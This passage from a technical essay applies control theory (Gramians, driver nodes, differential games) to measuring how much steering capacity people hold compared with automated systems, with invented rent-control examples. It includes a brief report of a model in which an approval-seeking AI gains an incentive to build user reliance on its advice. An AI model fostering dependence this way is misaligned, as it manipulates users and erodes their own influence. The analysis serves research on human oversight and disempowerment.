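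Ballotta and colleagues explain a 2014 result by Olshevsky that turns the choice of driver nodes into a covering problem. A left eigenvector v of A defines a combination of node values, v′x, that evolves independently of all other combinations. If no input acts on a node in that combination, the inputs cannot affect it. When all the eigenvalues of A differ, the driver nodes must therefore include at least one node from every such combination, and for almost all input strengths this is also enough to make the system controllable. In Lall's example of two nodes that swap values, the combinations are the sum and the difference of the two values. Each includes both nodes, so an input to either node alone is enough.

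Finding the smallest set that meets every combination is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Olshevsky proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of c log n of the smallest, for some constant c. Greedy selection by rank guarantees a set within a constant multiple of log n of the smallest, so it is about as good as any fast method can be in the worst case. Typical cases are much easier. On random directed networks of up to 100 nodes, greedy selection never needed more than two driver nodes, and it needed only one in over 99 per cent of cases.

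*Minimal Actuator Selection for Linear Time Invariant Systems* (2026) extends the covering approach to inputs chosen from a fixed list, each of which may act on several nodes. This setup is closer to a social system, where nobody can design a new input for each variable.

Reaching a single target can take far fewer inputs than reaching all of them. In *Minimal Reachability is Hard To Approximate*, Jadbabaie, Olshevsky and colleagues (2017) describe a star in which n − 1 nodes feed one central node and have no incoming edges. Full controllability requires an input at each of the n − 1 nodes, but one input is enough to raise the central node alone.

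Those few inputs are harder to find, however, than the inputs for full control. Jadbabaie and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of 2^(c(log n)^(1−δ)) of the smallest, for any δ between 0 and 1 and some constant c. This factor eventually exceeds every power of log n. The result holds even if the final state may miss the target by some margin.

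Greedy selection fails here because some inputs help only in combination with others. Suppose the target is (−1, 1, 1) and the available pushes are (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). The first and third are perpendicular to the target, so using either or both gets the state no closer to it. With all three, the state can reach the target exactly. Earlier papers had claimed a logarithmic guarantee for this problem, based on a lemma that this example disproves.

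Driving every node uses at most n times as many nodes as the smallest set. The theorem doesn't rule out an algorithm that always comes within a factor √n of the smallest set, because √n grows faster than the factor in the theorem. Ballotta and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that even the slightest improvement on driving every node is intractable.

The theorem assumes that some problems in NP have no randomised algorithm that runs in quasi-polynomial time, meaning n^((log n)^c) steps for a constant c. A related but stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm for n variables whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n.

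This leaves the hardness of reaching one target intact, because that theorem would lose its basis only if someone found a quasi-polynomial algorithm. An algorithm that takes 2^(√n) steps would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but it is much slower than quasi-polynomial. For a million variables it needs 2^1000 steps, while n^(log n) is about 2^397, and the gap widens as n grows. The result for full controllability rests on the still weaker assumption that P and NP differ, which also survives. The refutation has no practical effect on placement problems. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

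### Spreading a budget over all nodes

Much of the difficulty comes from having to include or exclude each input entirely. Sato and Terasaki (2022), in *Controllability scores for selecting control nodes of large-scale network systems*, avoid it by giving every node its own input and dividing a fixed budget among them. Node i receives a share p_i, the shares add up to 1, and the input at node i has strength √p_i. The Gramian squares the strengths, so it is linear in the shares:

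W(p) = p_1W_1 + p_2W_2 + … + p_nW_n.

The volumetric controllability score is the division that maximises det W, and the average energy controllability score is the division that minimises tr(W⁻¹). Both problems are convex, so a division that no small change can improve is the best one, and a computer can find it by repeated small adjustments.

The scores also avoid a problem with ranking nodes by how well each could steer the network alone. *Controllability Allocation Scores for Targeted Network Intervention* points out that the Gramian of a single input is often nearly singular in a large network, which makes rankings based on it unreliable.

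A score is meaningful only if the best division is unique. Sato and Terasaki proved uniqueness for stable systems and some unstable ones, and Sato cites a later proof that covers any A at almost every horizon. The best Gramian is always unique, so the best division is also unique if no two divisions produce the same Gramian. This holds when the matrices W_1 to W_n are linearly independent. With a fixed list of inputs and chosen outcomes, uniqueness can fail. For example, if two inputs push in the same direction with the same strength, any split between them gives the same Gramian. *Controllability Allocation Scores for Targeted Network Intervention* gives a rank condition that excludes such cases, and shows that if it holds at one horizon, the solution is unique at almost all horizons. *Infinite-horizon controllability scores for linear time-invariant systems* (2026) extends the scores to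 an unlimited horizon.

For the four-node ring, the two scores divide the budget as follows:

| Node | Share that maximises the determinant | Share that minimises average energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.3% | 26.5% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 24.3% |
| 3 | 21.3% | 22.5% |
| 4 | 26.4% | 26.7% |

Nodes 1 and 4 have the two highest shares on both scores, but using them as the driver nodes gives about a third of the Gramian determinant that nodes 2 and 4 give, and takes more than twice the average energy. The scores describe the best way to spread a hypothetical budget over all nodes, so taking the k highest-scoring nodes is not a reliable way to choose k inputs. The shares also don't measure how much influence any node has now.

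### Why credit depends on the order of counting

The same interactions that make placement hard also make it hard to say how much of a system's steering capacity comes from a particular input. Suppose node 1 of the ring has an input, and inputs at nodes 2 and 3 join it. Together they multiply the determinant by about 15,600. How much of this is due to node 2 depends on which of them comes first:

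| Order | Factor from node 2 | Factor from node 3 | Node 2's share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 2, then node 3 | 381 | 41 | 62% |
| Node 3, then node 2 | 9.7 | 1,617 | 23% |

Rank and the smallest eigenvalue give more extreme results. Any single input makes the ring controllable, so the first input raises the rank from zero to four and later inputs add nothing. For the two unconnected nodes whose Gramian was diag(0.01, 0.01), the smallest eigenvalue stays at zero until the second input is added.

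The same applies to groups of inputs, such as those controlled by people and those controlled by automated systems. Measuring how much capacity would be lost if a group withdrew is equivalent to counting that group last. This understates its role if the other group can do the same things, and it can credit both groups with the whole capacity if each is indispensable. Measuring what a group could do alone is equivalent to counting it first, which gives two indispensable groups no credit. Only the trace gives the same result in every order.

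## Dividing the Gramian between human and automated inputs

Although most measures give a group of inputs different credit depending on the order of counting, the Gramian itself divides cleanly. Put the columns of B that people control in a matrix B_h and the columns that automated systems control in a matrix B_m. The model becomes

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B_h u_h(t) + B_m u_m(t).

Multiplying B by its transpose pairs each column only with itself, so BB′ = B_hB_h′ + B_mB_m′. Every term of the Gramian then splits in the same way:

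A^k BB′(A′)^k = A^k B_hB_h′(A′)^k + A^k B_mB_m′(A′)^k.

Adding the terms from k = 0 to k = T − 1 gives

W = W_h + W_m.

The human Gramian W_h is the one the system would have if only people acted, and the automated Gramian W_m is the one it would have if only software acted. The two add up to the full Gramian W only if A stays the same whoever acts, which rules out automated inputs that respond to the state. The sum also counts a unit of human input as the same energy as a unit of automated input. If people can change their inputs only at intervals, W_h is different, but the two Gramians still add up to W.

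Comparing people and software in this way is a proposal. Each step follows from standard results, but no published study appears to have divided a Gramian between human and AI inputs. The nearest attempt, *Can Competition Outperform Collaboration?* (Ballotta, Como and colleagues, 2022), studies networks in which some agents misbehave. It treats the misbehaving agents as inputs and the regular agents as the state, and uses the trace of the resulting Gramian to judge how easily the misbehaving agents can steer the regular ones. In simulated networks of 100 agents, denser connections generally lowered the trace, which suggests that the misbehaving agents would need more energy. The paper calculates the Gramian only for the misbehaving agents' inputs, so it doesn't compare the two groups.

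Engineers also split B when a machine loses control of some of its actuators. *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority* (2022) puts the working actuators in one matrix and the malfunctioning ones in another. *Energetic Resilience of Linear Driftless Systems* (2024) cites a case on the International Space Station, where a module lost control of some thrusters and other thrusters had to counteract them.

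### Three ways to compare the two sides

The simplest comparison is the energy each side needs to reach a target z alone. With the automated inputs at zero, the earlier derivation applies to B_h, so people need z′W_h⁻¹z. Software alone needs z′W_m⁻¹z. If one side cannot reach the target, the energy it needs is infinite.

The two sides could also cooperate and reach the target at the least total energy. The cheapest joint input is U = M′W⁻¹z, where M contains the effects of all inputs. Let M_h contain the effects of the human inputs. The human part of the plan is U_h = M_h′W⁻¹z, and since M_hM_h′ = W_h, its energy is

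U_h′U_h = z′W⁻¹W_hW⁻¹z.

The automated part has the same form with W_m, and the two add up to the joint minimum, z′W⁻¹z. The human share of effort is the human part divided by this total. The minimum-energy plan relies most on the inputs that have the most effect, so the side that steers more easily supplies more of the effort. A high human share therefore doesn't mean that people are struggling.

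The third comparison gives a human share for each independent direction instead of for a chosen target. Take any single outcome c′x, such as the average of two prices. One unit of energy moves it by √(c′Wc) if both sides act and by √(c′W_hc) if only people do. The ratio c′W_hc / c′Wc is therefore the human share of the capacity to move that outcome. Its highest and lowest values, and the others in between at which it is stationary, are the solutions μ of

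W_h v = μ W v.

The human shares μ are the n generalized eigenvalues of W_h with respect to W, one per direction, and all lie between 0 and 1. Since W_m = W − W_h, the automated inputs have the share 1 − μ in the same direction.

Along these directions, all three comparisons agree. For the target z = Wv, the human share of joint effort is μ, people alone need 1/μ times the joint energy, and software alone needs 1/(1 − μ) times the joint energy. For a target that mixes several directions, the human share is the average of their μ values, weighted by the joint energy each component requires.

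The shares also survive a change of units. If the new state is Sx, the Gramians become SW_hS′ and SWS′. Setting ṽ = (S′)⁻¹v gives

SW_hS′ṽ = SW_hv = μSWv = μ(SWS′)ṽ,

so every μ stays the same.

In the earlier two-node network, with its link of 0.1, people push node 1, and software now gets an input at node 2. Over two steps, W_h = [1.25 0.05; 0.05 0.01] and W_m = [0 0; 0 1.25]. The traces are almost equal, but the human shares by direction are 100 per cent and 0.6 per cent. Only people can move node 1. To move node 2 alone, they still need 125 units of energy, while software needs 0.8.

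### What an overall share of 67 per cent can hide

Suppose a city has two variables, public support for rent control and the average rent. People have most of the influence over support, and landlords' pricing software has most of the influence over rents. The numbers are invented:

W_h = diag(4, 0.01) and W_m = diag(1, 1).

The human trace is 4.01 out of a total of 6.01, or 67 per cent, which suggests that people do most of the steering. The energies for particular targets look quite different:

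| Target (support, rent) | People alone | Software alone | Both together | Human share of joint effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.20 | 80% |
| (0, 1) | 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 1% |
| (1, 1) | 100.25 | 2 | 1.19 | 14% |

People need 100 times as much energy as software does to move rents, and they hold about 1 per cent of the joint capacity. The generalized eigenvalues are 4/5 and 0.01/1.01, which match the 80 and 1 per cent in the first two rows.

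The overall figure would also have been a poor warning that people were losing influence over rents. If their entry for rent had once been 1, the same as the software's, their share of the trace would have been 71 per cent. That share would have fallen by only five points while their share of the capacity to move rents fell from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. If their entry for support had also risen from 4 to 6 over the same period, their share of the trace would have risen to 75 per cent.

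Recording rent in a unit ten times smaller would lower the human share of the trace from 67 to 5 per cent, but the human shares of the two directions would still be 80 and 1 per cent.

The human share can fall either because people lose steering capacity or because the software gains it. If the software's entry for rent rose from 1 to 100, the human share would fall from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, but people acting alone would still need 100 units of energy to move rents. Telling the two cases apart therefore requires knowing both the human share and the energy people need when acting alone.

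### Which measures divide, and how to share the rest

The Gramian's trace, like the Gramian itself, is the sum of a human part and an automated part. Summers and colleagues prove that the same holds for any weighted trace, tr(CWC′), so an analyst can leave out variables or weight them and still separate the two parts.

Economists already divide sums of this kind using forecast error variance decomposition, which attributes the unpredictable variation in a variable to different types of shock. The covariance matrix of the forecast errors is also a Gramian, with independent, standardised shocks as the random inputs. In a simulated economy in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), monetary policy shocks account for about 16 per cent of the variation in the output gap at longer horizons, and supply shocks for about 75 per cent of the variation in inflation. An economist could instead sort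 the shocks into human and automated ones.

The result would measure past activity rather than capacity, since a regulator who never intervenes adds no variance, whatever their powers. Data on the variables alone also don't determine how much variance comes from each source. *Nonlinear Forecast Error Variance Decompositions with Hermite Polynomials* (2025) points out that the split by forecast horizon is always identifiable, but the split by source needs further assumptions about how each shock enters the system.

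The determinant, the rank, the smallest eigenvalue and the average energy don't divide in general. In the rent example the determinants are 0.04 for people, 1 for software and 5.05 for both, so most of the joint value exists only when both sides act. The usual way to share out such a surplus is the Shapley value, which averages a contributor's added value over every order of joining. With two groups there are only two orders, and for a measure f the human credit is

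½ [f(people) − f(nobody)] + ½ [f(both) − f(software)].

As *Efficient Computation of the Shapley Value for Game-Theoretic Network Centrality* (2014) recounts, Shapley proved that no other division meets a certain set of fairness conditions. One of these, efficiency, requires the credits to add up to the total. For the rent example the credits are:

| Measure | People only | Software only | Both | Human credit |
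|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 4.01 | 2 | 6.01 | 67% |
| Rank | 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Determinant | 0.04 | 1 | 5.05 | 40% |
| Smallest eigenvalue | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 | 1% |

Averaging over orders removes one arbitrary choice, but the human credit still ranges from 1 to 67 per cent depending on the measure. Of the four measures, the determinant gives the best single figure because its credit doesn't depend on units. With two variables, that credit always equals the plain average of the human shares by direction, here 80 and 1 per cent, so it hides the loss of influence over rents. The two sides' smallest eigenvalues add up to the combined one in this table only because rent is the hardest direction for both. The average energy is infinite when nobody acts, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly.

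The credit can also depend on how many contributors the analyst counts. If two companies each own half of the software's capacity and the analyst counts them separately, the human credit measured by rank falls from a half to a third, although nothing in the city has changed.

Researchers have used the Shapley value to divide credit between a person and an AI system for the effect of a single past action, rather than for steering capacity. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) simulate a clinician and an AI assistant treating a patient with sepsis. In one failed case, they estimate that the treatment would have had an 82 per cent chance of success if the clinician had overridden the assistant at step 10. About 46 per cent of the override's effect comes from what the clinician and the assistant would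 have done afterwards, and the Shapley value divides this part between them. The rest comes from changes in the patient's condition.

### Channels with a person and a machine in them

The comparison depends on which columns go into B_h and which into B_m, and many channels don't clearly belong in either. Anthropic classed 52 per cent of conversations with its Claude assistant in November 2025 as augmented use, in which a person and the model work together, and 45 per cent as automated use. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) proposes tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems "primarily" make, and the proportion of widely consumed content that humans primarily create. Anyone using these measures would have to decide what "primarily" means in each case.

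*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes users who asked an AI what to do about relationships, careers and family conflicts and received direct instructions and complete scripts for their messages. When a person acts on such advice, the last step is human, but assigning the whole action to B_h would count the AI's choices as human ones.

European law doesn't always classify a decision by who takes the last step. In *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union announced, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score is itself an automated decision if banks give it a determining role in granting loans. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, explains that the court relied on a finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

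Software that carries out a person's instruction raises the opposite problem. The Model Law on Automated Contracting, drafted by the UN trade law commission UNCITRAL, attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. An unexpected outcome alone does not change this. Of the two rules, one protects loan applicants and the other makes sure that somebody answers for a contract, but neither was meant to measure influence.

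When a person instructs a program, we can often split the input channel by who makes each choice. If an investor tells a program to sell 1,000 shares by Friday, the investor chooses the total and the program chooses the timing. The total can then enter the model as an input in B_h, and the timing as a separate input in B_m. An instruction such as "maximise profit" leaves nearly every choice to the program.

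Advice is harder to split, because the person and the machine may choose the same thing. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure the human contribution as

H(Z|Y) / H(Z),

where Z is the final action, Y is the machine's recommendation and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The ratio is the share of the uncertainty about the action that remains once one knows the recommendation. Suppose a machine recommends approval and refusal equally often, and a person follows it 95 per cent of the time in both cases. The human contribution is 29 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is 8 per cent. Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon system whose operator always has the final word, and conclude that the human contribution is often low even then.

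The ratio measures how much a person differs from the machine, which is not quite the same as the person's influence. An expert who independently reaches the machine's conclusions scores close to zero, while someone who ignores the machine and tosses a coin scores 100 per cent. Douer and Meyer's later paper, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), adds a separate measure of how reasonable the person's action was.

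### How one channel moves the result

In the rent example, suppose that diag(3, 0) of the human Gramian comes from people who campaign as their AI assistants advise. The landlords' pricing software contributes diag(0, 1) to the automated Gramian. Either channel could reasonably go on the other side:

| Classification | Human share of trace | Human share, support | Human share, rent |
|---|---|---|---|
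| Original | 67% | 80% | 1% |
| Advised campaigners count as automated | 17% | 20% | 1% |
| Pricing software counts as human | 83% | 80% | 100% |
| Both changes | 33% | 20% | 100% |

The joint Gramian is diag(5, 1.01) in every row, so the rows describe the same city with different labels. Counting the pricing software as human puts tenants in the same group as the landlords, but without the landlords' software, tenants still need 100 units of energy to move rents by one.

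A human and an automatic controller can also share a channel in proportion. *Composite Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control of Co-Driving Vehicles* (2025) sets a car's steering input to (1 − σ) times the driver's input plus σ times the controller's. If the steering channel has the Gramian W_c, the driver's part is (1 − σ)²W_c and the controller's is σ²W_c. With equal authority, each part is a quarter of W_c and the sum is half of W_c, because halving an input's gain quarters its Gramian. No single value of σ describes the split in that design, because the controller gains authority when the two steer the same way and the driver dominates when they conflict.

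The same formula can describe advice on average. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who follows an AI's advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance changes with use:

ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε(t) + η(1 − ε(t)),

where η is how strongly the advice builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it rises from zero and levels off at two thirds. If the advised campaigners in the rent example follow this path, the human share of the capacity to change public support falls from 80 to 36 per cent, with no change in who formally takes part.

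A classification based on a short trial could therefore be wrong later. In one of Oberman's examples, an AI that seeks the user's approval has no reason to build reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds, but does in sessions of sixteen. The model leaves out people who use advice to form a different plan, such as a driver who infers traffic ahead from a suggested turn and picks another route. Counting such people as partly automated would understate their influence.

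Some machines influence a channel without adding any input to it. *Data-driven Koopman Operators for Model-based Shared Control of Human-Machine Systems* (2020) describes a system in which the machine only blocks harmful inputs from the human operator. The machine has no column in B, so W_m is zero and the human share is 100 per cent in every direction, even if the machine blocks half of the operator's inputs. A content filter on a social platform is similar. People write every post, so the division would assign all the influence to them, whatever the filter removes.

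## When automated inputs react to or oppose human inputs

Software can make human inputs less effective without touching them. The split of the Gramian into W_h and W_m assumes that both sides fix their inputs in advance, but most automated systems respond to what they measure. Pricing software, for example, adjusts rents as vacancies change. Suppose the automated input is feedback of the form u_m = Kx, where the matrix K sets how strongly each automated input responds to each variable. Substituting this into the model gives

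x(t+1) = (A + B_mK) x(t) + B_h u_h(t).

People now steer a system whose dynamics matrix is A + B_mK, and their Gramian becomes

W_h = B_hB_h′ + (A + B_mK)B_hB_h′(A + B_mK)′ + …

Their own channels, B_h, are the same as before, but every term after the first can change.

### One variable, several automated policies

A single variable shows how large the change can be. Let

dx/dt = −x + u_h + u_m, with u_m = −kx.

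The two terms in x combine to give dx/dt = −(1 + k)x + u_h. The variable decays at rate 1 + k, so people need 2(1 + k) units of energy to bring it to 1 over a long horizon. Without feedback (k = 0), they need 2 units. With k = 9, the software pulls the variable back towards zero, and they need 20. With k = −0.9, the software reinforces any departure from zero, and they need only 0.2.

The software has the same input in all three cases, so its capacity, W_m, is 0.5 throughout. While people follow their lowest-energy path, the software uses k²/(2(1 + k)) units of energy, which is 4.05 for both k = 9 and k = −0.9. People therefore need 100 times as much energy with k = 9 as with k = −0.9, even though the software's capacity and energy use are the same. The gap is wider for holding the variable at 1, which takes people 100 units of energy per unit of time with k = 9 and 0.01 with k = −0.9.

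Reinforcing human inputs doesn't always help people steer. With k = −0.9, the software amplifies everyone's inputs, along with accidental disturbances, and makes a change harder to undo. Returning the variable from 1 to 0 within one unit of time takes 0.90 units of energy, compared with 0.31 without feedback.

Software that helps needs to know what people are trying to achieve. Let it pull the variable towards a set point g, so that u_m = k(g − x). Without human input the variable now settles at kg/(1 + k), and people have to supply only the rest of the move. Their energy is

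2(1 + k) × (1 − kg/(1 + k))².

| Automated input | Human Gramian | Human energy to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 2 |
| Pulls towards 0, k = 9 | 0.05 | 20 |
| Pulls towards 0.5, k = 9 | 0.05 | 6.05 |
| Pulls towards 1, k = 9 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Pulls towards −1, k = 9 | 0.05 | 72.2 |
| Reinforces departures from 0, k = −0.9 | 5 | 0.2 |

If the set point matches the human target, the human energy is 2/(1 + k), which falls towards zero as the feedback gets stronger. But if people change their target to −1 while the software still pulls towards 1, they need 72.2 units of energy.

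The energy humans need to steer the system therefore depends on the automated side's policy as well as its capacity. The Gramian reflects only part of that policy. It is 0.05 in all four rows with k = 9 because a set point changes where the system drifts, not how it responds to pushes. A company could move people from one row to another with a software update, without changing anyone's formal powers.

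Feedback can also remove a direction from human reach. In the earlier two-node network, where people push node 1 and software has an input at node 2, people need 125 units of energy to move only node 2. If the software subtracts a tenth of node 1's value from node 2 at every step, it cancels the link between the nodes, and no human input can move node 2. If people apply the same inputs as before, 10 followed by −5, the software uses one unit of energy to cancel their effect on node 2. If the software instead adds 0.9 times node 1's value to node 2 at every step, the link's strength rises to 1, and people need only 1.25 units to move only node 2.

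### Assistance as the system that the user steers

*Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (Aronson and Short, 2024) treats a robot's assistance as part of the system that the user has to control, which avoids assumptions about how the user behaves. It analyses shared autonomy, a common method in which the robot tries to infer the user's goal from a fixed list. After each user command, the robot updates the probability of each goal and takes the action with the best expected value.

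The logarithms of these probabilities form the state of the assistance. Each command adds to them and nothing fades, so evidence for the first goal accumulates for as long as the user pursues it. If the user then switches goals, the effort needed before the robot detects the change is proportional to the effort already made towards the first goal. For example, if each command shifts the log-odds between two goals by one, it takes 100 commands towards the second goal to cancel 100 towards the first.

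Aronson and Short propose a leak, which multiplies the old log-probabilities by a factor below 1 at each step. With a factor of 0.9, the log-odds in the example cannot exceed 10, and seven commands are enough to reverse them no matter how long the user pursued the first goal.

No user command can make the robot take certain actions. The robot picks the action with the highest weighted sum of values across the goals, and the user can change only the weights, so it never picks an action that is worse than some alternative for every goal. In open space, with targets as goals, the robot always moves towards the region that the targets enclose (their convex hull) and never leaves it once inside. The user can stop it anywhere in that region, but only by shifting the weights, which Aronson and Short compare to driving a car using only the cruise control.

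These results are mathematical, and the proposed leak still needs testing with users. They show that someone whose goal is missing from the list may be unable to reach it however much effort they make, a limit that no energy figure would reveal.

### When the two sides pull in opposite directions

A fixed feedback rule can get in people's way without aiming to. An opponent chooses its inputs to do the most damage. Suppose people must bring the state to a target, and z is the displacement they would need if the software did nothing. An automated plan U_m moves the final state by M_mU_m, so people have to supply z − M_mU_m instead. If they know the plan, this takes them

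(z − M_mU_m)′ W_h⁻¹ (z − M_mU_m)

units of energy. Let the software maximise this amount minus its own energy, U_m′U_m. Both terms grow with the square of the automated input. If the human cost grows faster in some direction, the software gains from ever larger inputs and the result has no upper limit. The result is finite for every target exactly when W_h − W_m is positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are above zero. The human energy minus the automated energy is then

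z′(W_h − W_m)⁻¹z.

The Gramians for the human and automated inputs are added when the inputs cooperate, and one is subtracted from the other when they conflict. The conflict case involves a form of relative controllability, in which one side must be able to push the system further than the other in every direction. Yu-Chi Ho, Arthur Bryson and Sheldon Baron solved linear games of this type in 1965, with a pursuer trying to catch an evader.

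The human shares by direction give the same test more simply. Since W_h − W_m equals (2μ − 1)W along a direction where the human share is μ, people can force every target only if they hold more than half of the joint capacity in every direction. In the rent example, they hold 80 per cent of the capacity to move public support. If the software opposes them, they need 0.44 units of energy to raise support by one unit, compared with 0.25 if it does nothing, and the software uses 0.11. They hold only 1 per cent of the capacity to move rents, so the software can increase the energy they need for that move without limit, while its own energy use rises more slowly.

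In continuous time, when both sides react to the state, the condition must hold for every remaining horizon, not only the full one. Otherwise the software can hold back its input until the remaining horizon favors it. This matters when people revise their inputs rarely or act with a delay. In the last stretch before the deadline, they can no longer affect the outcome, so their Gramian for that stretch is zero while the software's is not. They cannot guarantee an exact result, however strong they were earlier, because the software can still change the state after their last effective input.

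Rents have no upper limit because the software can use unlimited control energy at a fixed penalty per unit. To rule out this kind of outcome, *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (Guan, Shames and Summers, 2026) requires a penalty on the opponent's input large enough to keep the game's value finite. It also covers the case where each side has its own noisy measurements. Each side's moves then affect the other's estimate of the state, which creates an incentive to mislead. The comparison of Gramians omits this incentive because it assumes both sides have full information.

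With fixed energy budgets, even the weaker side can sometimes succeed. Baron (1966), in *Differential Games and Manual Control*, gives such budgets to an interceptor and a target that accelerate in the same way. If T is the time left, each has the Gramian W = T³/3 for its final position. Let z be the distance by which the interceptor would miss if neither side acted again. The least energy E_p that the pursuer needs against an evader with energy E_e satisfies

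√E_p = |z|/√W + √E_e.

Even on a perfect collision course, the pursuer needs as much energy as the evader has. The same reasoning applies to rents if the ratio between the two sides' capacities stays the same however much time remains. With one unit of energy, the software can move rents one unit in the wrong direction, so people need enough energy to move them two units in the right direction instead of one. That takes 400 units of energy, compared with 100 if nobody resists.

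Baron also put a NASA research pilot in the pursuer's place, against a computer that evaded optimally. After about 50 attempts in one afternoon, the pilot's smallest misses were about 16 feet in one task and 15 in the other. The pilot tended to begin without accelerating, although the optimal strategy accelerates hardest at the start. The pilot performed poorly when relying on a display of current positions, and considerably better after learning to read one that showed the predicted miss. This was a demonstration with one trained subject, but it illustrates a limit of the Gramian, which gives the energy a perfect planner would need. People who plan less well need more, and how much more depends partly on the information they have.

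### Losing control of some inputs

Engineers who study broken or hijacked machines usually assume that the lost inputs can take any value up to a fixed cap without penalty. A target is resiliently reachable if the remaining inputs can bring the system there whatever the lost inputs do. The controller of the remaining inputs can measure the lost inputs and respond to them.

Planning for the worst case makes more sense against an attacker than against an accident. *Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram, 2022) gives the example of a network that breaks down if one particular node fails. A random fault among n nodes hits that node with probability 1/n, but an attacker can target it directly.

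In *Quantitative Resilience of Generalized Integrators*, Bouvier, Xu and Ornik (2023) define a graded, time-based measure of resilience to losing control of some inputs. They divide the shortest time to reach a target before the loss by the shortest time after it, assuming the lost inputs cause the greatest possible delay, and take the lowest ratio over all targets. Suppose the remaining inputs can move a single variable at a speed of 3 and the lost input can move it at a speed of 1. Together they could move it at 4, but after the loss only a speed of 2 is guaranteed, so the ratio is 0.5. If the lost input were as strong as the remaining ones combined, the ratio would be zero.

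*Energetic Resilience of Linear Driftless Systems* uses energy instead of time. It compares the least energy needed with all inputs working to the highest total after the loss, counting the energy of the lost input itself. The example is an underwater robot with three engines:

dx/dt = 2u₁ + u₂ + u₃ and dy/dt = 0.2u₁ − u₂ + u₃.

The robot loses control of its third engine and has to return from 10 units away in 10 units of time. The paper reports that this takes up to about 20 times as much energy as it would with full control, while the paper's general formula gives an upper bound of 33 times. If the robot starts on the x-axis, the energy rises from 1.7 to 34.

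That factor understates the problem because no engine is supposed to exceed an input of 1, and the calculation for the x-axis requires 1.36 from the first engine. Within the cap, the two remaining engines can guarantee a return in that time from only 2 units away, compared with 38 before the loss. Returning from 10 units away would take 19 times as long as before.

*Approximate Energetic Resilience of Nonlinear Systems under Partial Loss of Control Authority* (Padmanabhan and Ornik, 2025) extends the energy measure to nonlinear systems by approximation. In an example where one of two inputs is lost, the worst case adds about 2,540 units of energy, close to the paper's upper bound of 2,640. But each input is capped at 1 and the task lasts one unit of time, so the two inputs together can use at most 2 units. The 2,540 figure therefore means that the remaining input cannot do the task.

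### Rival influences on a network of opinions

Opinion models bring these ideas closer to social systems. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, each person repeatedly mixes the opinion they started with and the current opinions of the people they listen to:

x_i(t+1) = θ_i x_i(0) + (1 − θ_i) × (weighted average of others' opinions at time t).

The number θ_i, between 0 and 1, is the person's stubbornness. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) gives the conditions under which opinions settle. If everyone can influence everyone else, directly or indirectly, opinions settle as long as someone is at least slightly stubborn. Each final opinion is then a weighted average of the initial ones, so disagreement can persist. For control purposes, this is the usual linear model plus a constant term, which, like a set point, does not change the Gramian.

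Stubbornness makes people harder to steer. In Ballotta and colleagues' study of misbehaving agents, the regular agents all have the same stubbornness λ, and the misbehaving agents influence them only through what the regular agents hear. The first term of the misbehaving agents' Gramian is therefore multiplied by (1 − λ)², the second by (1 − λ)⁴, and so on. With λ = 0.2, the first two terms fall to 64 and 41 per cent of their original size. Steering the regular agents to any given displacement then takes at least 56 per cent more energy than without stubbornness.

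Agents who protect themselves by discounting everyone also ignore useful information from one another. Ballotta and colleagues measure how far the regular agents end up from the average of their own initial observations. Complete stubbornness was never best, and in many of their simulations the best level of stubbornness was only between 0.1 and 0.2. Stubbornness also raises the energy needed by a public health campaign as much as that needed by a network of bots.

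Gentil and Bhaya (2026), in *Competitive One-Step-Ahead Control of Friedkin–Johnsen Networks*, let several outside players compete to influence such a network. At each step, every player chooses the input that minimises the squared distance between the next opinions and the player's own goal, plus a penalty γ times the squared input. Each player's best choice depends on what the others do, but there is always exactly one combination of inputs from which nobody gains by deviating. When all the players follow it, the dynamics matrix A becomes

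(I + BΓ⁻¹B′)⁻¹A,

where Γ is a diagonal matrix of the players' penalties. The matrix BΓ⁻¹B′ is a one-step Gramian in which inexpensive inputs count for more. If an opinion would otherwise keep 0.9 of its value at each step, a single player with an input of strength 1 and a penalty of 1 reduces this to 0.45. Anyone else who pushes on that opinion finds that the effect fades much faster, as with the automated feedback on a single variable.

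In an example with three people and two players, one player wants only the first person to hold opinion 1 and the other wants only the third person to. At the resulting equilibrium, the players' combined cost in one step was 16.8 per cent higher than if they had coordinated. Gentil and Bhaya then made the players disagree about one person at a time:

| Person | Weight in the long-run consensus without players | Shift in opinions per unit of disagreement | Extra cost from competition |
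|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.489 | 0.201 |
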